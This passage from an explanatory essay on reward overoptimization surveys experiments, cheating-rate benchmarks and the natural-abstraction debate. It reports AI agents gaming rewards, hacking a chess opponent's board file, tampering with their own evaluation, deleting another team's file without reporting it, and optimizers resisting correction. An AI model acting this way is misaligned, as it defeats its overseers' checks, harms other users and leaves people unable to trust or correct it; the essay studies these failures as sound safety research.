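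Any statement about likelihood needs a prior, a probability for each possible set of values before training. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal companion to the paper by Cross and colleagues, considers a prior that favors simple value functions. How simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or small as you like. Marklund and colleagues avoid choosing a language by assuming independent values, which is also a prior.

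### The authors' own revision

Nobody appears to have published an independent reply to the theorem as of early December 2026. The closest thing is a November follow-up by Marklund and colleagues to their own March paper. An early version of the March paper defined catastrophe by how well a maximally competent agent would do with a goal unrelated to human preferences. In the follow-up, they called this definition problematic because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to achieve, which isn't obvious.

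They now use two other reference points. Baseline value is what people can expect if they don't deploy the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences, drawn from the distribution that takes the shortest computer program to describe. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

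They illustrate this with a 48-by-48 grid, where people want to be near one square and far from another. These people's past effort has brought them close to the good square, and they keep moving towards it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from their present position and 3.7 from expected progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so η is 0.5.

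A loss in the grid example isn't much of a catastrophe, so they also consider Minecraft, a computer game in which players build cities out of blocks. A short program can describe a world of random blocks or empty air, but not a good city. The orthogonal value is therefore the value of a world without the city. Losing the city would be terrible for someone who spent years building it, but a malicious agent could do worse, such as filling the world with buildings shaped like giant spiders to torment a player who fears them.

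The new definition doesn't change the mathematics of Theorem 1. When all outcomes have independent values with the same distribution, a target chosen without information about those values gives the average value of an outcome, whatever the agent achieves. The revision matters more outside the theorem, where this result can't be assumed.

### Targets that can change

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that knows its environment perfectly and pursues a fixed target that depends only on outcomes. Many current systems don't fit this description. Developers often stop training early and release a model whose parameters no longer change. Such a model isn't explicitly maximizing anything, but Marklund and colleagues note that it might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when it would be safe. The theorem also doesn't cover rules about actions, such as Carlsmith's proposal that AIs refuse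 to take power.

An agent that learns people's preferences during operation could do without most of this information. In the rooms example, the agent could enter a room first and then ask which box to open. The answer needs to cover only that room, so it takes 4 bits instead of 4 million. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could correct the agent as they watch it, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from the environment itself.

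The agent has to ask before it does anything irreversible, the person who answers has to be able to tell a safe box from a dangerous one, and the agent has to accept the answer. If the agent is already maximizing an earlier target, it has the same reason to avoid correction that Shah's optimizer had to disable the undo button.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, proposed something similar in an essay on the "era of experience". Users would report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust its reward function to correct any misalignment, so a little human data could guide a great deal of independent learning. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this plan won't work. It starts from the known problems that systems exploit loopholes in their targets and can learn goals that match the intended ones only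 in training.

The proposal also makes good user feedback the fixed top-level goal, and that goal is itself a proxy. If the grid agent could keep its users satisfied by hiding the risk of a blackout, it would have a reason to do so.

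## What experiments show when mismatch and pressure vary

To test the combined view, researchers have to change mismatch and pressure separately and measure the true goal each time, which usually takes thousands of human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by using another AI model in place of the human judges.

### A reward model as the true goal

The experiment treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the true goal. This model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labeled as the better answer. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these labels from up to 90,000 of the pairs, and each served as a proxy for the gold scores.

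The researchers then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimization progressed. A proxy that is larger or trained on more data has a smaller mismatch with the gold model. Generating more answers in best-of-n, or training for longer in reinforcement learning, applies more pressure. GPT-3 is far behind current models, but researchers still copy the experiment's design.

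As the pressure grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose gold score is 0. The coefficient α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values for both. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from theory, so a good fit alone would prove little. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

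The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd². Since d² is the KL divergence, the loss is β times the KL divergence. If β measures the mismatch, this expresses the combined view that harm equals mismatch multiplied by pressure. The gain grows only in proportion to d, so the loss eventually outweighs it unless β is 0.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is 0:

value of d at the peak = α/(2β)

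gold score at the peak = α²/(4β)

Halving β doubles both. For example, suppose α is 1.2 and compare a proxy with β = 0.4 to a better one with β = 0.2. These values are only for illustration, and the scores are in standard deviations of the gold score:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers generated (n) | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
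| 2 | 4 | 147 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | −1.6 | 1.6 |

The worse proxy works best with about 25 answers, and at 22,000 the whole gain has disappeared. The better proxy peaks at 22,000 answers, and its peak is twice as high. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence and here multiplies the number of answers by almost 900.

In reinforcement learning, the peak is even more sensitive to β. The peak occurs where log d = α/β − 1, and its height is β times that value of d. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, because its slope becomes infinite there.

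Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed error alone would not make the gold score fall. This is plausible, but the curves don't prove it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are linked. Such a link could produce the same shape even among answers like those in the proxy's training data.

Overoptimization also occurs in training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as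 the reinforcement learning formula, so it is unclear from the data which of the two is right. Smaller models relied more on answer length, and correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization.

Nathan Lambert, in lecture slides on RLHF, says the same pattern is common in practice. The reward keeps climbing, so the training run looks healthy, but scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

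### Better proxies and more data

Changing the proxy's size was the cleanest way to vary the mismatch. In the best-of-n experiments, Gao and colleagues found that both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and β fell as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, they could keep α the same for every size, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by lowering β, which mainly delayed the decline and did little for the early gains.

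The amount of data had a less regular effect, and no simple formula linked it to α and β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones changed nothing.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for that missing relationship with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their Qwen3 proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached by optimizing against each proxy. This peak grew in proportion to √(log M), apart from an additive constant.

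Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any other answer. Even a perfect user of the data can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of many random answers is only slightly better than the best of a few. Aouad and colleagues proved this limit:

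gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true value among the answers, K is the highest KL divergence allowed and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Even if every answer were relevant to every question, the gain could be at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data would raise the limit by 37%.

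The formula also suggests how much optimization pressure a proxy can support. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), allowing more KL divergence can't raise the ceiling. In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence is roughly the logarithm of n, so the useful number of answers could grow as fast as the number of comparisons. However, the procedure that Aouad and colleagues construct for reaching the limit guarantees only growth with the square root of the number of comparisons. The limit is more restrictive for reinforcement learning, where Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Training twice as long therefore quadruples the KL divergence, while twice as much data adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful amount.

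The theorem explains the ceiling but not the decline after the peak. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives an average score to every answer it has no data about. Optimizing harder against this proxy may stop helping, but it never does harm on average. Real reward models may instead give very high scores to answers they have no data about, as in extremal Goodhart.

The experiments support the slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and only 57.1% for a straight line in M. The formula fit significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies, and it still fit reasonably well when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels. However, Aouad and colleagues never trained the language model. They selected from, or reweighted, 8,192 answers to each question,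 so best-of-n reached only about 8 nats.

### What a synthetic judge cannot show

In all three sets of experiments, an AI model's judgments define what counts as good. This removes one kind of mismatch, the gap between what the judge approves and what people really want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was supposed to learn from human feedback how to grasp a ball. It learned only to look as if it were grasping the ball, and the people watching approved. No synthetic experiment can reproduce this mistake, because the judge's approval is the true goal by definition.

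The gold model may also share errors with the proxy. If both overrate a confident tone, an answer that merely sounds more confident will count as a real improvement, and the experiment will understate the harm. The experiment could also overstate the harm, because the gold model is itself a trained network and may incorrectly score the answers that strong optimization produces. Part of the measured decline could therefore be an error in the gold score, and human judges would be needed to detect it.

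The scores also measure how good a chatbot's answers are, so the worst result is a bad answer. The experiments therefore support the claim that more search finds more of a proxy's errors, but they provide little evidence about whether disastrous options exist or whether a proxy would rate them highest. The combined view also depends on those two assumptions.

Finally, the models could not tamper with the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that the curves might break down once models could. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and took over the computers running their own evaluation were strong enough to do so.

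### Stronger agents with the same reward

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt varied the pressure in another way, by keeping a flawed reward and making the agent more capable. They changed the size of the agent's neural network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

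In one simulation, an agent controls a car about to merge onto a highway. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars, and the true goal is a short average travel time. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows the cars already on the highway. Suppose merging would leave ten cars driving at 20 mph. If one car stops on the ramp and the other nine drive at 30 mph, the average speed rises to 27 mph, but the stopped car never arrives.

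Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes in behavior phase transitions. A small increase in capability made the agent switch to a qualitatively different behavior, and the true reward dropped sharply. Such failures are hard to predict, because tests on the smaller networks would have shown only successful merging.

In the language model experiments, by contrast, a larger model didn't exploit the proxy more. When Gao and colleagues replaced their language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with.

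The language model comparison covered only two sizes, so it could have missed a trend. A difference between the tasks may also explain the result. In the highway simulation, a larger network could find a strategy that a smaller one missed. Both language models only had to write answers, and the training procedure determined the amount of optimization, not any planning by the model. A more capable system therefore adds optimization pressure mainly when it does some of the searching itself.

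Reasoning models search for solutions before they act. In February 2025, TIME reported on an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, two of the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, tried to hack their opponent without the researchers suggesting it. In one game, o1-preview changed the file that stored the positions of the pieces. The slightly older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such tricks only after the researchers prompted them to.

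This fits the idea that heavier reinforcement learning leads to more cheating, but the models also differed in ability, data and developer. Anthropic provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which faulty training tasks taught a version of Claude to cheat. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes large-scale reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks as a plausible picture of an ordinary training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating. Optimization pressure was strong in both cases, and the flaws in the tasks caused the difference in cheating.

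But flaws and pressure together don't always produce cheating. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples of cheating. Reinforcement learning can only reward an exploit that the model tries, so a model that never tries it may not learn it.

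### A reward that ignores the answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, kept a very large mismatch fixed and increased the pressure. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the text, but not on whether the answer was right.

During training the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%:

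| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average number of legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before, but the higher figure covers only about 35 answers. In a smaller test, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five. These results don't show whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse.

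The flat true reward hides most of the damage because Sahoo and Shenk score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. Before training, 50% of the responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. By this measure, a model that guesses is almost as good as one that gives no answer. Whether an experiment shows a plateau or a collapse can therefore depend on how researchers score missing answers.

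The collapse occurred because the length limit often cut off responses before the answer. Each response could contain at most 256 tokens, and the model was instructed to put its answer at the end. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which was more than would fit. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half.

This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features, because the proxy left out the answer, which competed with length for a fixed budget of tokens. The failure also took little optimization pressure, since training lasted about four hours on a single chip and the proxy ended far below 6, the highest value the reward formula allows.

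Sahoo and Shenk also argue that never answering is the optimal response to such a reward, but this is true only if answering makes the text shorter or uses up tokens that could have earned more reward. The formula gives two equally long texts with the same citations and jargon the same score, even if only one contains an answer. The model may have learned not to answer, or it may have reached the token limit before it could. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that for later work.

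### Cheating rates of current agents

In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often current agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

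| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are at the top of this table, though they are among the most capable models available. If capability alone caused cheating, they would be near the bottom. All the models faced the same scenarios with the same loopholes, so the differences in cheating came from the models. Training probably gave some of them a better idea of what people meant by the task. Capability and mismatch can therefore vary separately, as the combined view assumes.

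The ranking doesn't show that optimization pressure is harmless, since developers change the training tasks, the amount of reinforcement learning and the safety training all at once, and Gray Swan measured only the result. A low rate could also mean that a model is better at recognizing a test. To isolate the effect of optimization pressure, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same flawed rewards for different lengths of time and compare them.

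The exact figures are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating rates differ between tests too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model, with a cheating rate of 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75%, and Grok 78%. Both tests place Claude Opus 5.5 among the more honest models and Grok among the less honest, but how often a model cheats depends on the opportunities it gets.

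The UK's AI Security Institute found a much smaller spread in cheating rates when it tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute saw no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. It considers these rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

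These figures measure how often agents cheat, not how much harm the cheating does. Even a low rate adds up in constant use. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says agents meet such opportunities many times a day and that the rate should be very close to 0%. At the measured rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once in 100 opportunities and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 times. But one case by a very capable agent with access to important systems could do more harm than 63 faked test results.

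### Extremal failures and ordinary loopholes

Much of this cheating exploits ordinary loopholes and is not extremal Goodhart. The US standards agency NIST describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 solved a few hacking exercises by finding the solutions online. In another benchmark, agents had to fix old errors in real software, but they could look up newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. A web search is one of the first things an agent might try, so these flaws in the grader are easy to find.

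The decline of the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments is probably a case of extremal Goodhart, because their proxies were useful guides over a considerable range and failed only when the search went further. Lambert mentions a stranger example, in which a model repeats rare tokens because they happen to trigger a high score from the reward model. Hardly anyone writes like that, so the reward model's preference data would contain almost no such text.

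Other cases are mixed. Stopping the car on the ramp is a simple action that doesn't require an extreme situation, but only the larger networks found it. In the legal experiment, the reward ignored correctness from the beginning, which is an ordinary flaw. But longer texts did little harm until they reached the token limit, when the relationship between length and answering changed abruptly.

An exploit can be sophisticated without being extremal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits into four levels. A model can exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts that look like sound reasoning, manipulate the evaluator, or tamper with the environment, for example by rewriting a test. Exaggerating length is the crudest of these but fits the extremal pattern best, because longer answers are often better up to a point, whereas a rewritten test was never evidence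 of good work.

The amount of search also helps distinguish the two kinds. Suppose an agent cheats in 14.1% of its attempts, as GPT-5.4 did in the British test, and the grader gives cheating the highest score. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs the agent 20 times and keeps the best-scoring result has a 95% chance of keeping one from an attempt that cheated. Choosing the best of 20 applies only about 2 nats of optimization pressure, compared with 10 nats in the largest best-of-n search by Gao and colleagues.

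However, this counts only the pressure applied after training. The agent may cheat so readily because reinforcement learning has already rewarded similar tricks thousands of times. It can also search as it reasons, considering and rejecting many plans before it acts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating cases included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. A loophole that looks like a first guess may therefore result from a great deal of optimization.

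## Whether better models shrink the mismatch faster than pressure grows

In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Even if every new model improved this much, restraining optimization may still be necessary, because newer models also search harder. By the formula for rare bad plans, the risk stays level only if the share of disastrous plans halves whenever the number of plans examined doubles. Whether translation or restraint deserves priority therefore depends first on whether that share falls faster than the number of plans grows.

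Suppose each generation of AI cuts the share of disastrous plans to a fifth of what it was and examines ten times as many plans. The mismatch shrinks, but the risk doubles with each generation, growing from 0.01% to about 10% after ten generations. If each generation examined only four times as many plans, the risk would fall by a fifth each time and end at about 0.001%.

Nobody knows these rates for real systems, and a cheating rate doesn't measure the share of plans that are disastrous. Much of the debate has therefore been about whether AIs will come to share human concepts just by getting better at understanding the world.

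### Natural abstraction

Wentworth thinks better models will probably shrink the mismatch faster than pressure grows. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same concepts, that these are mostly the concepts humans use, and that they mostly come from information that still matters far from where it started.

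Wentworth's mathematical work concerns the third part. A water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. The vibrations of its molecules also carry information, but noise wipes it out over a short distance. His telephone theorem shows that in a world where things directly affect only what is near them, the only information that stays relevant over a long distance is what passes almost perfectly from each layer of surroundings to the next. An AI or a person trying to predict or influence distant things would have to work with that information.

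Wentworth has since made the idea more exact with what he calls a natural latent. This is a summary of a system that you can work out from any one part, and once you know it, studying one part tells you almost nothing more about the others. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box comes close. A thermometer gives the same reading in either half of the box, and once you know the temperature, the molecules in one half barely help you predict those in the other. Two minds with very different models of the same system can translate such a summary between them. But the mathematics doesn't show that "human well-being" is a summary of this kind.

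Wentworth also argues from the way babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures of a million bits each, and a rule for "apple" could give a separate yes or no for every one. Each labeled example gives the answer for a single picture, so a learner with no expectations would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Because babies need only one or two, they must start with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can mean. Natural abstraction would explain this, but so would something peculiar to human brains, which an AI might lack.

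Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI to this hypothesis. He guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects it and expects AIs to have concepts alien to people, at least where it matters. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom entirely reasonable. He gives this possibility a probability of about 10–20%, which alone would imply a similar chance of catastrophe.

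In his extreme case, people build goal-seeking AIs that are far more powerful than humanity and can't hold a faithful translation of human concepts. Designers can't give such an AI human values or tell it to do what people mean, because it can't represent what they mean. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human, perhaps something that used fewer resources. People die once one of these AIs applies enough optimization pressure for its imperfect translation to fail, as the combined view would predict. In a less extreme version, a faithful translation exists but is very long, so designers need great precision to instill it.

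One commenter objected that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't read human science either. It would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments and would be bad at manipulating people. This is a good objection to the extreme case. It doesn't apply to an AI that shares human concepts of physics but not of values, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

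Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts that involve actions and the uses of things, and the worst match for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up as well as on the outside world.

Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand", which depends on how human brains work. An AI may have nothing like mental effort, so it might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective in this way, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The concepts that matter most for safety would then be the least likely to match between humans and AIs.

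Another commenter answered that an AI has to predict people, whose behavior depends on their make-up. Treating people as having goals predicts them efficiently, so a good predictor should represent their values fairly explicitly. Wentworth made a similar point about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do, but said it might still need the concept to model people, and designers could use it there. He also said that the first things he wants from a strong AI are hard science and engineering, which shouldn't need many reflective concepts, and that corrigibility may not be reflective after all.

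This answer weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI can study humans to learn a concept that depends on human nature. But predicting people may require several concepts of what they value. What people pursue often differs from what they say they care about, and both may differ from what they would want after long reflection. A good predictor could represent all three, but designers would still have to choose one and make the AI act on it.

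### Having a concept and acting on it

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably aim an AI at the intended concept, even if the AI contains a good enough version of it. He guessed that this was the larger part of the disagreement. Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree much about this. He doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either, and hopes instead for methods such as retargeting the AI's search.

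So even if natural abstraction is true, the mismatch could remain large. A chatbot may represent both "true" and "what the rater will believe", and if raters sometimes reward convincing mistakes, training favors the second. In the follow-up discussion with Shah in 2020, Wentworth said that no amount of cleverness helps an AI if its data about human values doesn't reliably point to them. A more capable model can make the mismatch worse, because it learns the raters' mistakes more exactly.

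### Whether models' concepts converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It gives three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favor simple solutions.

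Huh and colleagues tested the idea on captioned images, giving the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they compared the ten items that each model placed closest to it. The score was the average fraction of items that the two lists shared. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is an average of 1.6 shared items, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance in a set of 1,024. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak agreement.

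Huh and colleagues also reported that language models trained only on text arrange colors much as people perceive them. Color perception depends partly on human eyes, so this is mild evidence that a model can learn from text a concept that depends on how people are built. But developers often try to make models imitate human reasoning, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could itself make models converge on human-like representations.

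Models that learn a task well don't necessarily converge. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyzes a simplified network in which different models can converge perfectly, but most of the solutions with the lowest training error aren't shared between models. What the models have in common therefore depends on which solution training finds.

Later studies narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Wider networks score higher by chance on some similarity measures, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, measured the remaining similarity, and counted only similarity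 above that level.

The correction mattered most for measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. On one of these, centered kernel alignment (CKA), it lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are.

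*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving shared neighbors less weight when the two models placed them at different distances. In one version, a 1% difference in relative distance reduced a neighbor's weight to 37%. The average score across 204 model pairs then fell to 5.8% of its original value.

Agreement also depends on how fine the comparison is. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million. With more items to choose from, the vision model and the language model each found closer neighbors, but not the same ones. For a photo of a car, a vision model might choose another car in the same pose, while a language model might choose a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two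 vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on very large sets.

When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the set grew. The models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words. Recent language models that did better on reasoning tests did not continue the earlier rise in similarity to vision models.

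Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the conflict between these studies to differences in how strong their tests are. Two models can pass a weak test, such as sharing neighbors, but fail a stronger one, such as agreeing on all distances. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the size of the set, because the ten nearest items lie closer together in a larger set. They also show that the correction Gröger and colleagues used can remove a real trend, so they consider it an open question whether models converge on the whole pattern.

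Language models can also encode a question similarly and then process it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. It divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A high score doesn't require training, since untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

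Usama and Chang also found that removing information about whether an answer would be correct changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This is weak support for Yudkowsky's doubt that a model will act on what it represents, because the classifier used to identify that information had found very little of it. Trained on one model, the classifier predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

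### Average agreement and extreme cases

All of these scores are averages, but extremal Goodhart depends on the few cases that a strong search selects. Suppose two models agree perfectly on the neighbors of 1,023 out of 1,024 items and share none for the last, a strange item far from all the others. Their score is 0.999. If one model's concept serves as the target and the strange item has the highest rating under that concept, a strong optimizer will choose the item on which the models disagree most.

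A low average doesn't prove that a concept is unsafe, either. The two models in the car example organize pictures differently, but both could still recognize a car crash and rate it as bad. Safety depends on whether the AI overrates something terrible, and none of these studies tests that.

Models can also represent a concept similarly and all get it wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of this kind can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, part of a network might respond both to happy people and to people who only look happy. That part could represent either "happy" or "happy or apparently happy". If the training data rarely separates the two, several models may learn the same mixed concept and score highly on similarity. An optimizer that targeted this concept could then fill the world with people who look happy but are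 miserable.

The evidence therefore supports a weak form of natural abstraction, in which models trained on human data share many broad categories. It is much too coarse to establish the precision that strong optimization requires. Most of the comparisons also involve pictures and captions rather than values, so they provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's main worry.

### From 95% to 99%

Shah's hope in 2020 allowed for AIs getting some concepts wrong at first. If a first solution removed 95% of the risk, people could use the resulting AI to help design a solution that translated the concepts better and removed 99%, and repeat the process until almost no risk was left. Shah thought the danger along the way could be reasonably small.

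Wentworth answered with the Korean analogy. Someone has a dictionary that is 95% accurate and uses it to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help with translating. The request may itself be mistranslated, just as the original text could be. "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" are nearly the same question. Wentworth thought that giving an AI either one as an instruction would produce very similar results until everything went wrong.

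He called this a problem of ground truth, meaning an independent way to find out the right answer. If the data can determine a quantity only to within 5%, smarter analysis of the same data won't reduce the error. Likewise, if an AI knows what people want with 95% accuracy, a smarter successor can't improve on that without new information about what they want.

Shah agreed that the process might fail at first, but said people could unplug the AI and try again. Each attempt would also provide ground truth about whether the AI had done what people wanted. Wentworth replied that this works worst for the rare errors that matter most. An error that occurs in 5% of tasks gives designers plenty of examples, but ordinary checks will seldom turn up one that occurs once in a million tasks. The AI would have to generalize correctly from very few examples, and designers would first have to convey to it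 what counts as generalizing correctly.

Wentworth also doubted that each improved AI would be useful enough to produce the next big improvement. He expected most of the value, like most of the risk, to lie in the rare cases, so he thought a 95% solution might provide only about 10% of the value, perhaps enough to reach a 96% solution. The 96% solution could provide 15% of the value and lead to a 96.5% solution. If each later gain were half the one before, the process would never get past 97%.

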